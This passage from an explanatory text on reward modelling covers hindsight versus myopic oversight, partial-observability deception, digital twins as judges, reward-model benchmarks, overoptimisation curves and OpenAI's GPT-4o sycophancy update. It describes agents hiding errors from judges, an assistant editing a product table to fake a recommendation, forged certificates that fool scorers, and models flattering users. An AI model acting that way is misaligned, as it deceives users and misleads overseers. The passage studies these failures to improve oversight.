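RLHS suits the ordinary shop better than MONA does. If the customer is the overseer under MONA, the false promise still earns a high rating because the customer can't see the product table. Using an overseer who can see the table would fix this, and for a shop that may be simpler than simulating every purchase.

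Now suppose the assistant can also edit the product table, which the simulator uses to predict outcomes. The assistant could change a screen's listed resolution to 8K and then recommend that screen. The simulated screen would have 8K resolution, so feedback based on hindsight would reward the deception. Under MONA, the overseer would rate the edit by itself, and the edit would get no credit from the later sale. An overseer who saw no good reason for the edit would give it a low rating, even without guessing what the assistant planned to do next.

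*MONA* makes a similar criticism of RLHS. It agrees that RLHS addresses flattery and other single-step exploits, but warns that hindsight can bring back multi-step ones. For future systems more capable than people, it suggests that it would be safer to rely on forecasts and to use other methods, such as giving overseers better tools, against single-step exploits. A present-day shopping assistant talks to a customer for a few minutes and can't change the records, so multi-step exploits are a much smaller concern there than the 71% of customers with the wrong product.

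### Judges who see only part of what happened

The customer who bought the $950 dishwasher saw the outcome but still lacked an important fact. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) show mathematically that this is a general problem for human feedback. They study a judge who sees only part of what an agent did, forms beliefs about the rest and compares actions accordingly. Ordinary RLHF treats these comparisons as if the judge had seen everything, so even with unlimited data it learns to maximise how good the results look to the judge.

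In one example, an agent installs software and leaves a log for the user. It can install normally, install with error messages switched off, or skip the installation. An installation that fails with the messages off leaves the same log as a skipped one.

Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. To the user, success is worth 6, skipping 0, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −6, because a hidden failure takes longer to discover. A normal installation is then worth 1 on average, and one with the messages off is worth 0. But a user who sees no message about the installation may think there is only a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure, and so value what happened at −0.6. To this user, switching the messages off appears to be worth

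0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 2.7

Ordinary RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. With these numbers, hiding errors looks better to the user unless they think a hidden failure is at least two-thirds likely.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*: the policy makes the judge overestimate its results more than the best policy would, and so appears to perform better. Making the judge more suspicious can cause a different problem, *overjustification*, in which the policy sacrifices real value to avoid being underestimated. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the user suspects that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to produce a long log to prove its success, although the user would rather not read it.

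Ordinary RLHF can't avoid some such failure whenever what looks best to the judge differs from what is best. Lang and colleagues prove that, if what happened fully determines what the judge sees, a policy that looks optimal but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is optimal but doesn't look it. The result also covers DPO and assumes that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry rule given their beliefs. Lang and colleagues expect real people to cause problems at least as bad.

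Developers who know what the judge saw and believed could try to correct for its limited view by looking for rewards that would explain its choices under those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of the installation examples, using a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew exactly. The corrected method found the best policy in three of them, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the judge's choices didn't give enough information to identify the right reward.

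In the remaining case, the corrected method still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether the error messages are on or off, so whether one of these successes is worth more than the other can't be inferred from the judge's choices. A reward that is much higher for success with the messages off fits the data as well as the true one, and more comparisons of the same logs would not rule it out.

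When the choices do contain enough information, small mistakes about the judge's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the learned reward. But nobody could list a real person's beliefs about everything a complex system might have done. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that matter to them, such as whether the software works. They also suggest combining many judgements based on the log with a few based on full inspections, which take more work, or letting the judge question the AI about what happened. Questioning helps only if the AI answers truthfully, and getting truthful answers from an AI that has learned to please the judge is an unsolved problem.

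## Measuring how closely the model matches people

The ratings in the last section can only serve as a reward at scale if a model of human judgement predicts them well. To check this, developers collect people's comparisons, keep some out of training and count how often the model picks the action the person picked. If it matches 700 of 1,000 held-out choices, its agreement is 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

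### Why agreement stops short of 100%

People disagree with each other, which limits how accurately a general model can predict their choices. Suppose 69 out of 100 customers prefer a reply that falsely promises an 8K screen to a truthful one. A model with no information about the individual customer does best by always predicting that they will prefer the false promise, so 69% is the highest accuracy it can average on pairs like this one.

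People also disagree with their own earlier answers. Researchers measure this by asking the same people the same questions again later. The share of answers that match is the *test-retest agreement*. Suppose a customer gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. Two of her answers match if both are the usual one (81%) or both are the other one (1%), so her test-retest agreement is 82%.

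Researchers often divide a model's raw accuracy by this figure. One example is Twin-2K-500, a public dataset from 2025 on 2,058 people in the United States. Language models that received a person's answers predicted other answers by the same person with an accuracy of 71.7%. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, give this as about 87.7% of the human benchmark, which implies that people's own consistency was about 81.8%:

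71.7 / 81.8 = 0.877

Dividing a model's accuracy by human consistency avoids penalizing the model for failing to predict answers that people wouldn't have repeated. But the division raises every score, and it raises scores most where people are least consistent. Suppose people repeat only 60% of their answers to some yes-or-no questions. Flipping a coin would match 50% of those answers, and 50/60 is 83%, so random guessing would score "83% of human consistency". A fairer calculation subtracts the 50% expected from guessing from both figures before dividing. Random guessing then scores (50 − 50)/(60 − 50), or 0%.

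A model can also score higher than test-retest agreement. The customer above repeats her own answer 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts her usual answer is right 90% of the time. Dividing 90% by 82% gives the model a score of 110% of human consistency. A model that scores 88% may therefore be more than 12 percentage points below the best possible score.

### What reward-model benchmarks test

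*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes RewardBench and its 2025 successor, RewardBench 2, as covering chat, reasoning and safety. Both rely mainly on general standards such as correctness and helpfulness, so a scorer can do well by recognising a good reply without being able to tell which of two good replies a particular person would want.

Personalized RewardBench tests the second ability with 2,830 pairs of replies. Each pair starts from a user's question and a list of what that user wants the answer to cover. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote one reply that follows the list and another that avoids it. Human annotators then rated the replies from 1 to 5. On the user's criteria, the replies that followed the list averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 in the three subject areas, and those that avoided it averaged between 1.44 and 1.49. Both kinds scored well on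 accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, with the replies that avoided the list averaging at least 4.3.

The table shows how often some of the scorers preferred the reply that followed the user's list.

| Scorer | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| InternLM2 reward model, 7 billion parameters | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
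| InternLM2 reward model, 20 billion parameters | 63.2% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| GPO, a method for group and personal preferences | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |

In the main test, the general scorers received the question and the replies but nothing about the user, because developers don't normally train such scorers to read a user's history. Their scores therefore show how well general taste predicts a stranger's preferences, not how well the scorers use personal information. Ma and colleagues attribute the better-than-chance results to an overlap between personal and general criteria. The replies that ignored the user's list were also rated slightly lower for general quality, by roughly 0.3 to 0.7 points, which could have helped the scorers too. The best scorer was also the model that had written the replies.

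Earlier experiments showed that a more accurate scorer doesn't always produce a better policy. Agreement on pairs can be a poor guide even in *best-of-n selection*, where the scorer picks one of n drafts at run time. If a scorer ranks seven of eight drafts correctly but puts the worst one first, it agrees with people on 75% of pairs (21 of 28) but always selects the worst draft. A scorer that instead gets seven pairs wrong among the lower-ranked drafts has the same 75% agreement and always selects the best draft.

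Ma and colleagues report that scorers' results on their benchmark correlate significantly better than results on earlier benchmarks with the quality of the replies obtained by using those scorers, in both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. They judged the replies by the same kind of personal criteria as the benchmark uses, so the finding mainly supports using the benchmark to predict the quality of personalised answers. The results of reinforcement learning are harder to predict, because training moves the policy towards replies unlike those in any fixed test set.

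A single score can also hide a specific weakness. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested reward models separately on six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They froze each reward model and trained a small classifier to detect each quality from the model's internal state. With UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, the classifier recognised coherent replies 90.9% of the time but told harmful replies from harmless ones only 54.5% of the time. With an ordinary chat model of the same size, the classifier reached 78.1% on harmlessness. Yet UltraRM's average over the six qualities was slightly higher, at 74.4% against 73.5%.

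Huo and colleagues found that results on their test correlated strongly with how well language models performed after reinforcement learning with each reward model. But the test shows what information a reward model contains, and the reward model's final score may not reflect all of it.

### How digital twins are built and tested

Developers usually build a digital twin by putting information about the person into the prompt and leaving the language model unchanged. Park's twins used interview transcripts. Twin-2K-500 uses a person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic choices and background. The questions took each person about 145 minutes to answer, and the answers fill about 128,000 characters.

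The published results seem to conflict. The interview-based twins matched participants' answers to a long-running survey of American attitudes about 85% as well as participants matched their own answers when asked again. By the same measure, the Twin-2K-500 twins reached about 88% on that dataset's questions. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited people from Twin-2K-500 back for 19 new studies and put the same questions to their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only about 0.20.

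The researchers also measured accuracy, with partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − average distance between the answers / width of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the distance is 1 and the width is 6, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The table compares full twins with versions of the same language model that received less information.

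| What the model was given | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the full twins more than 500 of a person's answers raised their accuracy by 0.014 over a model given no information about the person, and by an insignificant 0.002 over a model given 14 background facts. Dividing accuracy by human consistency would hide how small these differences are. The earlier figures imply that people were 81.8% consistent. If they were equally consistent on the new questions, the full twins would reach 91% of human consistency, the model given no information 90%, and random answers 77%.

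The interviews may have added more accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite 86% for Park's twins that used both interviews and surveys, compared with 74% for twins that used only demographic facts. Peng and colleagues object that the interview data are not public, so other researchers can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. Overlap could raise the score because an interviewee who talks about their politics for ten minutes has already answered much of a survey about politics.

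### Average answers and individual differences

All of these figures can be true at once, because average answers are easier to predict than individual differences. Suppose a shop asks its customers to rate two statements from 1 to 7. Nearly all of them give "assistants should tell the truth" a 6 or 7, and "shops should phone me at night" a 1 or 2. A model that answers 6 and 2 for every customer doesn't predict how customers differ, yet its ratings are within one point of nearly every customer's and, like theirs, are higher for the first statement than for the second.

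A correlation depends on what researchers compare. The interview study compared answers across questions, separately for each person. Peng and colleagues compared answers across people, separately for each question. A high correlation is much harder to reach this way because knowing which answers are popular no longer helps.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports both accuracy and correlation for twins based on Twin-2K-500. Accuracy over 17 tasks was between 67.8% and 72.0%, depending on the language model. Correlations within each person's answers were medium to large, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. The same twins produced both results, so the conflict comes mainly from the choice of measure.

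Accuracy can also fail to reflect what a model captures about individuals. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar backgrounds rate their feeling of having no control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographic facts answer 3 for both, while full twins answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, so the two kinds of twin are equally accurate, but only the full twins place the two people in the right order.

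The full twins' answers still varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the answers of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. More data about a person won't necessarily fix this. Zhang and Ma found that twins predicted personality nearly as well from the most relevant answers as from all the data the researchers had. For a shopping assistant, a customer's reactions to earlier recommendations might be more useful than hundreds of answers about other subjects.

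Some of the twins' errors matter particularly when twins are used to judge an AI system. In the new studies, the twins' answers were more favourable to hiring by algorithm than those of the people they represented, and rated online targeting as less intrusive. A reward based on such twins could therefore favour automated decisions that those people would reject. The twins were also less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education, so the reward would serve these customers worse than others.

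Twins' answers also tend to reflect more knowledge than people have. When Zhang and Ma's twins were asked to estimate the number of African countries, those based on three of the language models gave the correct figure, 54, more than 90% of the time. In a question about a risky vaccine, about 45% of people refused it, compared with between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins based on five of the models. A twin whose answers draw on knowledge the person lacks is a poor guide to what that person would believe, such as whether they would believe an assistant's false promise.

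Newer language models have improved on some of these results but not all. Most of the models that Zhang and Ma tested reproduced between five and seven of 16 known effects in human decision-making, while DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation they obtained was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off.

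### When a twin can replace a person's answer

Even a flawed twin could be useful if it reduced the number of people that researchers have to ask. Wang and colleagues examined this in September 2026. They define *statistical substitutability* as the extent to which twins can reduce human measurement without making the conclusions less valid or less precise. They rely on an existing method, prediction-powered inference, which combines many twins' answers with a smaller number of human ones:

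estimate = λ × average twin answer for people not asked + average of (human answer − λ × twin answer) for people asked

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the twins' ratings get. Suppose 100 customers give an assistant an average rating of 4.0, while their twins give it 5.0. The twins of 10,000 other customers give it 5.2. Since the first group's twins rated the assistant one point too high, the formula with λ at 1 subtracts one point from 5.2, which gives an estimate of 4.2 for all customers.

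The twins make the estimate more precise only if they predict which customers give higher ratings than others; removing the error isn't enough. If the correlation between human and twin answers is ρ, the twins can reduce the estimate's variance by at most a fraction ρ². With a correlation of 0.20, the reduction is at most 4%, so adding thousands of twins to 100 human answers would improve precision about as much as asking four more people.

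The researchers applied this to 12 experiments in Twin-2K-500 that compare two groups. The median correlation was 0.028 between the twins' predictions and people's actual answers within the same group. One experiment tested framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss. The twins reproduced the average effect fairly well, at 0.94 standard deviations against 0.76 for people, but their correlation with individual answers was 0.003. Another experiment had the highest correlation, 0.26, but the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction.

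A study that had recruited only 90% of its planned participants would need a correlation of about 0.32 for twins to make up for the missing 10%. None of the 12 experiments reached that level. Wang and colleagues then tested a more favourable case, a study of how negatively Democrats and Republicans view each other, where a person's party is directly relevant. GPT-5.4 did best of six models, with an average correlation of 0.22. The largest possible reduction in variance across the models was only 6.9%.

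Using 500 human answers to correct the averages cut the error in GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of the gaps between the parties from 46.6 points to 3.5. Twins can therefore be useful for predicting how customers in general will rate an assistant, provided developers also ask some real customers. The evidence for using a twin to judge on behalf of one particular customer is much weaker.

### Users who correct an assistant

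A simulated user has to react to an assistant at the right moment and for the right reason, not just choose an answer from a scale. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo et al., 2026) describes a system that turns a user's corrections of a coding agent into lasting rules, such as deleting temporary files before finishing. The main experiments used simulated users, so the paper also tests the simulation on the records of five AI researchers working with coding agents.

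The records contained 790 moments, 357 in which the researcher had corrected the agent and 433 similar ones in which they had not. The simulator made a correction in 95% of the first group and made none in 94% of the second. But it identified the exact preference behind a correction only 66.8% of the time.

That last figure matters most when corrections are used for training. Suppose a real user objects because the agent left temporary files behind, and the simulator objects to the same work because the explanation is too long. The simulator has intervened at the right moment, but the agent will learn to write shorter explanations and will keep leaving the files behind.

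The timing may also be less reliable in ordinary use than in the test, where nearly half of the moments called for a correction. If only one moment in 20 did in ordinary use, and the simulator still wrongly objected in 6% of the others, it would make about 48 justified corrections and 57 unjustified ones in 1,000 moments, so more than half of its objections would be mistaken.

Agents using TellOnce violated the simulated users' preferences much less often. In one case, the rate fell from 73.6% of test questions with the best rival system to 34.7%. However, the same language model, GPT-6 Luna, wrote the simulated users' corrections, helped to turn them into rules and scored the violations. The researchers' records are therefore the main evidence that the simulated preferences behave like real users' preferences.

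### Judging a simulator by the assistant it trains

Developers can judge a simulated user by whether training with it produces an assistant that people like better, rather than by how closely it resembles a person. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had written to chatbots.

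The researchers then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing with two assistants at once and choose the better reply at each turn. The table also shows how language-model judges scored each assistant, from 0 to 100, in conversations with the two simulators.

| How the assistant was trained | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with simulator trained on real messages | People's preference over the original assistant |
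|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| With the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| With the simulator trained on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The second assistant improved by 20 points when measured in conversations with the role-playing simulator, but people saw no improvement. Role-playing language models tend to write clear, cooperative messages, so the assistant had little practice with users who are vague or leave things out. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator did well with both simulators, and people preferred it.

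Making the role-playing simulator look more realistic improved the assistant trained with it, but less than using a simulator trained on real messages. On a test built from real conversations, the assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator beat the original assistant 55% of the time. Starting each simulated conversation with a real user's message raised this to 60%, and adding personalities such as an impatient user raised it to 61%. The assistant trained with the simulator that had learned from real messages won 68% of the time. Using a larger and more capable language model for the role-playing simulator did not significantly improve the results.

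Among simulators trained on real messages, the larger ones predicted users' messages better and also produced better assistants when used for training. Accuracy at predicting real messages might therefore be an easy measure of a simulator's value, though the comparison covered only three sizes of the same model. Suh and colleagues consider it an open question how to measure a simulator's resemblance to people. They suggest testing each assistant with simulators that were not used to train it, as a practical substitute for a study with people.

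The simulators in this study only wrote the user's messages. Separate language models, which could see what the user was trying to achieve, supplied the reward. The results therefore don't show which simulator would give the most accurate ratings. The assistants also had only 3 billion parameters. Still, a 20-point gain that people can't detect is a strong reason not to test an assistant only with the simulator used to train it.

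### What a better test would include

Developers testing a personal human model should report its accuracy for each individual and compare it with the accuracy of a model given no data about that person. If a customer agrees with the majority on 80 of 100 pairs, a model that always predicts the majority's choice scores 80% but is wrong on all 20 pairs where the customer disagrees. Developers should report accuracy on those 20 pairs separately. They should also report accuracy on the other 80, because a model that always predicted the opposite of the majority's choice would get all 20 right.

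The test should also measure *calibration*, which means that when a model gives a 70% chance that a person will prefer a reply, people do so about 70% of the time. Agreement alone doesn't show this. In the earlier example, 55% of readers preferred one style. A model that predicts this preference with 55% confidence and one that predicts it with 95% confidence both agree with readers 55% of the time. But the loss described earlier, which penalises confident mistakes, averages 0.69 for the first model and 1.38 for the second. Calibration matters whenever a system has to decide whether it is sure enough to act without asking.

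Huo and colleagues offer a way to tell when a reward model's score may be unreliable. They compare the model's internal state for a new reply with its typical states for replies whose qualities people have labelled. A large distance suggests that the score has little to do with any of those qualities. Using this distance as a measure of confidence improved the trained language model's win rate on a public test by 5.2 points over their baseline.

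Some test cases should be unfamiliar, because a language model may have read about the familiar ones. Peng and colleagues tested whether twins tend to accept a default option, as people do. The twins showed a strong effect in a well-known published experiment but none in a newly designed one. The actions being judged should also include unfamiliar ones, so a reward model also needs to be tested on replies from the policy it has trained.

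Finally, the test should include deliberately bad behaviour. If only ten of 1,000 held-out pairs contain a lie, a scorer that prefers the lie every time loses just one percentage point of accuracy. An overall score can also hide weak performance on one kind of task. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three reward models that score videos of robots against human ratings of real attempts. The models ordered pairs of attempts as people did 72% to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% of the time for using tools, where guessing would give 50%.

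All three gave scores that were too high. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but the scores kept rising because the robot seemed to be making progress. Tian and colleagues attribute such errors to training data that consist almost entirely of successful attempts. Researchers often discard failed attempts. Artificial failures, such as a successful video with its frames out of order, don't look like robots' real mistakes.

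The researchers then gave one of the models examples of failure in its prompt. Written descriptions of failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved its ordering by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores for those failures improved it by about 10% on the hardest ones. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the benefit might be smaller on a new task.

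Tian and colleagues argue that data on successes alone can't show how often a reward model approves of failures. One objection is that nobody can collect every kind of failure, and that it would be better for reward models to report their uncertainty. They answer that developers couldn't check the reported uncertainty without data on failures.

Bad examples are much easier to make for a shopping assistant than for a robot. Developers can write false promises, misleading omissions and recommendations based on an altered product table, then check how the human model scores them. The people who supply the correct answers need to see the true product table. Otherwise they could be deceived just as a customer would be, and the human model could pass the test by making the same mistake.

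## What happens when the score is optimised

Tests of a reward model cover only a sample of actions. An optimiser searches for the actions with the highest scores, and an action can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The harder the optimiser searches, the more overrated actions it finds. A reward model can therefore be accurate on nearly everything a policy does before training but very inaccurate on what it does afterwards.

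### How selection finds the errors

Suppose the shopping assistant writes several drafts and sends the one with the highest score. In 999 drafts out of 1,000, the score equals the draft's true quality, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The remaining draft includes a forged laboratory certificate for the screen. Its true quality is −5, but the scorer gives it 5 because its training data included no forged certificates. The scorer can misrank a random pair of drafts only if the pair includes a forgery, so it ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly.

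| Drafts per customer | Chance of sending a forgery | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.8% | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.37 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.53 | −2.79 |

The average score keeps rising as drafts are added, but true quality peaks at about 12 drafts. After that, more drafts barely improve the best honest reply, and they make it more likely that one of them contains a forgery, and that draft always scores highest.

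A simple inequality shows how much protection a low average error gives:

average error after optimisation ≤ largest increase in any reply's probability × average error before

Choosing one of n drafts makes any given reply at most n times as likely to be sent as it would be with a single draft. The scorer's average error on ordinary drafts is 0.01, so with eight drafts the average error on the replies sent is at most 0.08. With 1,000 drafts the limit is 10, which is too high to offer any protection.

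If scores range from 0 to 1 and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best policy can make a reply up to e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as it was before training. Even if the average error in the scores is only 0.001 on the starting model's replies, it could still be large on the trained policy's replies.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a related result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023). A policy trained on the scores that best fit the comparisons can fail, while one trained on deliberately pessimistic estimates succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant replies well enough.

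### The curves measured in 2022

Measuring this decline with people would take a very large number of judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a small model and treated the large model's score as the true quality of the replies.

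They expressed the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With the starting policy's quality set to 0, the curves were

best-of-n selection: quality = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: quality = d × (α − β × ln d)

The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β determines how strongly optimisation eventually reduces it.

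Take best-of-n selection with α at 1 and β at 0.2. Quality peaks at a distance of 2.5, where it is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25, and returns to 0 at a distance of 5. The KL divergence for n drafts is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

so the peak comes at about 1,400 drafts, while losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. If its α is 1 and its β is 0.5, quality peaks at a distance of about 2.7 and returns to 0 at about 7.4.

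Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

Random error in the scores explains only part of these curves. If quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, then on average

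gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is a real gain in quality, so optimisation never makes the replies worse. Quality can fall only if the errors change as the replies become more unusual. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to give them higher scores and continues to do so after extra length has stopped helping.

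Larger reward models had a smaller β in both methods, so optimising against them did less damage. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

These curves don't account for mistakes by the people whose judgement a reward model learns, because in the experiments the large reward model's scores were correct by definition.

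### What later measurements changed

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

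Gao and colleagues had found no clear formula for the effect of more data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their mathematical model, the highest possible gain over the starting policy is

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible replies, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of replies that suit a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M replies and contain no information about any others, so a policy can do no better than pick the best suitable reply among those 2M. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. When p is 1 and K is not tightly limited, increasing the comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about 24%.

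This argument mostly leaves out the ability of real reward models to generalise from one reply to another, so Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's kind of experiment with newer models. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of the human judge, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best quality reached by selection grew with the square root of the logarithm of M, as predicted, even when random noise changed a third of the labels.

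The plain logarithm of M fitted the data almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. The experiments also simulated the effect of training by reweighting a fixed set of replies instead of training a policy, and they did not use human preferences.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* trained policies using language-model judges that compared short stories. A larger judge generally produced a better policy, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. But a judge with 79.2% accuracy on a fixed test produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

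The size of the policy also seemed to matter more than it had in 2022, when policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With a judge that reasoned before answering, the two smallest policies in the new study peaked at around 460 steps, near the end of training, while the policy with 4 billion parameters peaked at about 320 and the one with 8 billion at about 130. Steps and KL divergence measure different things, so the results don't directly conflict, but a training length that is safe for a small policy may be too long for a large one.

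That study measured quality with another language model, trained on Reddit votes, which may itself have missed some flaws. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line. When a different judge compared stories from the two types of training, the type that had usually won earlier won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges that reason produced better policies than judges that don't, provided the reasoning judges had learned from the reasoning of the judge used to measure quality. But with enough training, a policy with 8 billion parameters also learned to write replies that misled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

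### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model can also be accurate but of little use for training. Suppose it ranks the assistant's eight drafts perfectly but scores them all between 0.500 and 0.507, because it uses the rest of its scale for replies the assistant almost never writes. Each score is then very close to the group's average, so the update barely changes the policy.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that this holds in general. They look at the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own replies. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

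variance^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result applies to the true reward as well as the one used in training. It also means the best reward model depends on the policy, since the same reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's replies and nearly identical scores to another's.

The researchers tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained other reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own replies and replies from a public dataset. They also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but reduced the differences between scores. They put all the rewards on the same scale to make their variances comparable.

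| Reward used in training | Variance on the policy's replies | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on the dataset's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's replies | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from the dataset's replies | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with reduced differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

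The reward with reduced differences ranked every pair correctly, but true quality improved more slowly with it than with less accurate rewards. One of the learned reward models even worked better than the true reward for the first couple of passes through the training data.

After one pass, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true quality. Accuracy on the policy's replies had a correlation of −0.28, partly because the researchers had deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward with low variance. The average of variance and accuracy correlated best, at 0.94. These correlations are rough because they come from only a few reward models.

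High variance in the scores speeds up learning towards whatever scores well, even if its true quality is poor. Razin and colleagues found that in longer training with a learned reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall. They also point out that selection at run time, by contrast, depends only on which draft scores highest, so a perfectly accurate scorer is always the best choice, however small the differences between its scores.

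### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

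OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

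Adding user ratings to the reward can make training favour flattery, even if the ratings are a useful signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.6 higher. If the ratings have a weight of 0.5, the honest answer still leads by 0.1. At a weight of 1, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training starts to favour it.

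Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI did not yet have a specific test for flattery and released the update because users had responded well. The user trial measured, among other things, the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had been trained on, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please users.

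This failure differs from the forged certificate, where the scorer wrongly predicted what people would think. The ratings in ChatGPT were people's real reactions, and even a perfect model of them might have rewarded flattery. Similarly, the simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose while the benefit to them fell. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

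*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from OpenAI, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its longer account, OpenAI also promised to test for flattery before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

### Stopping early

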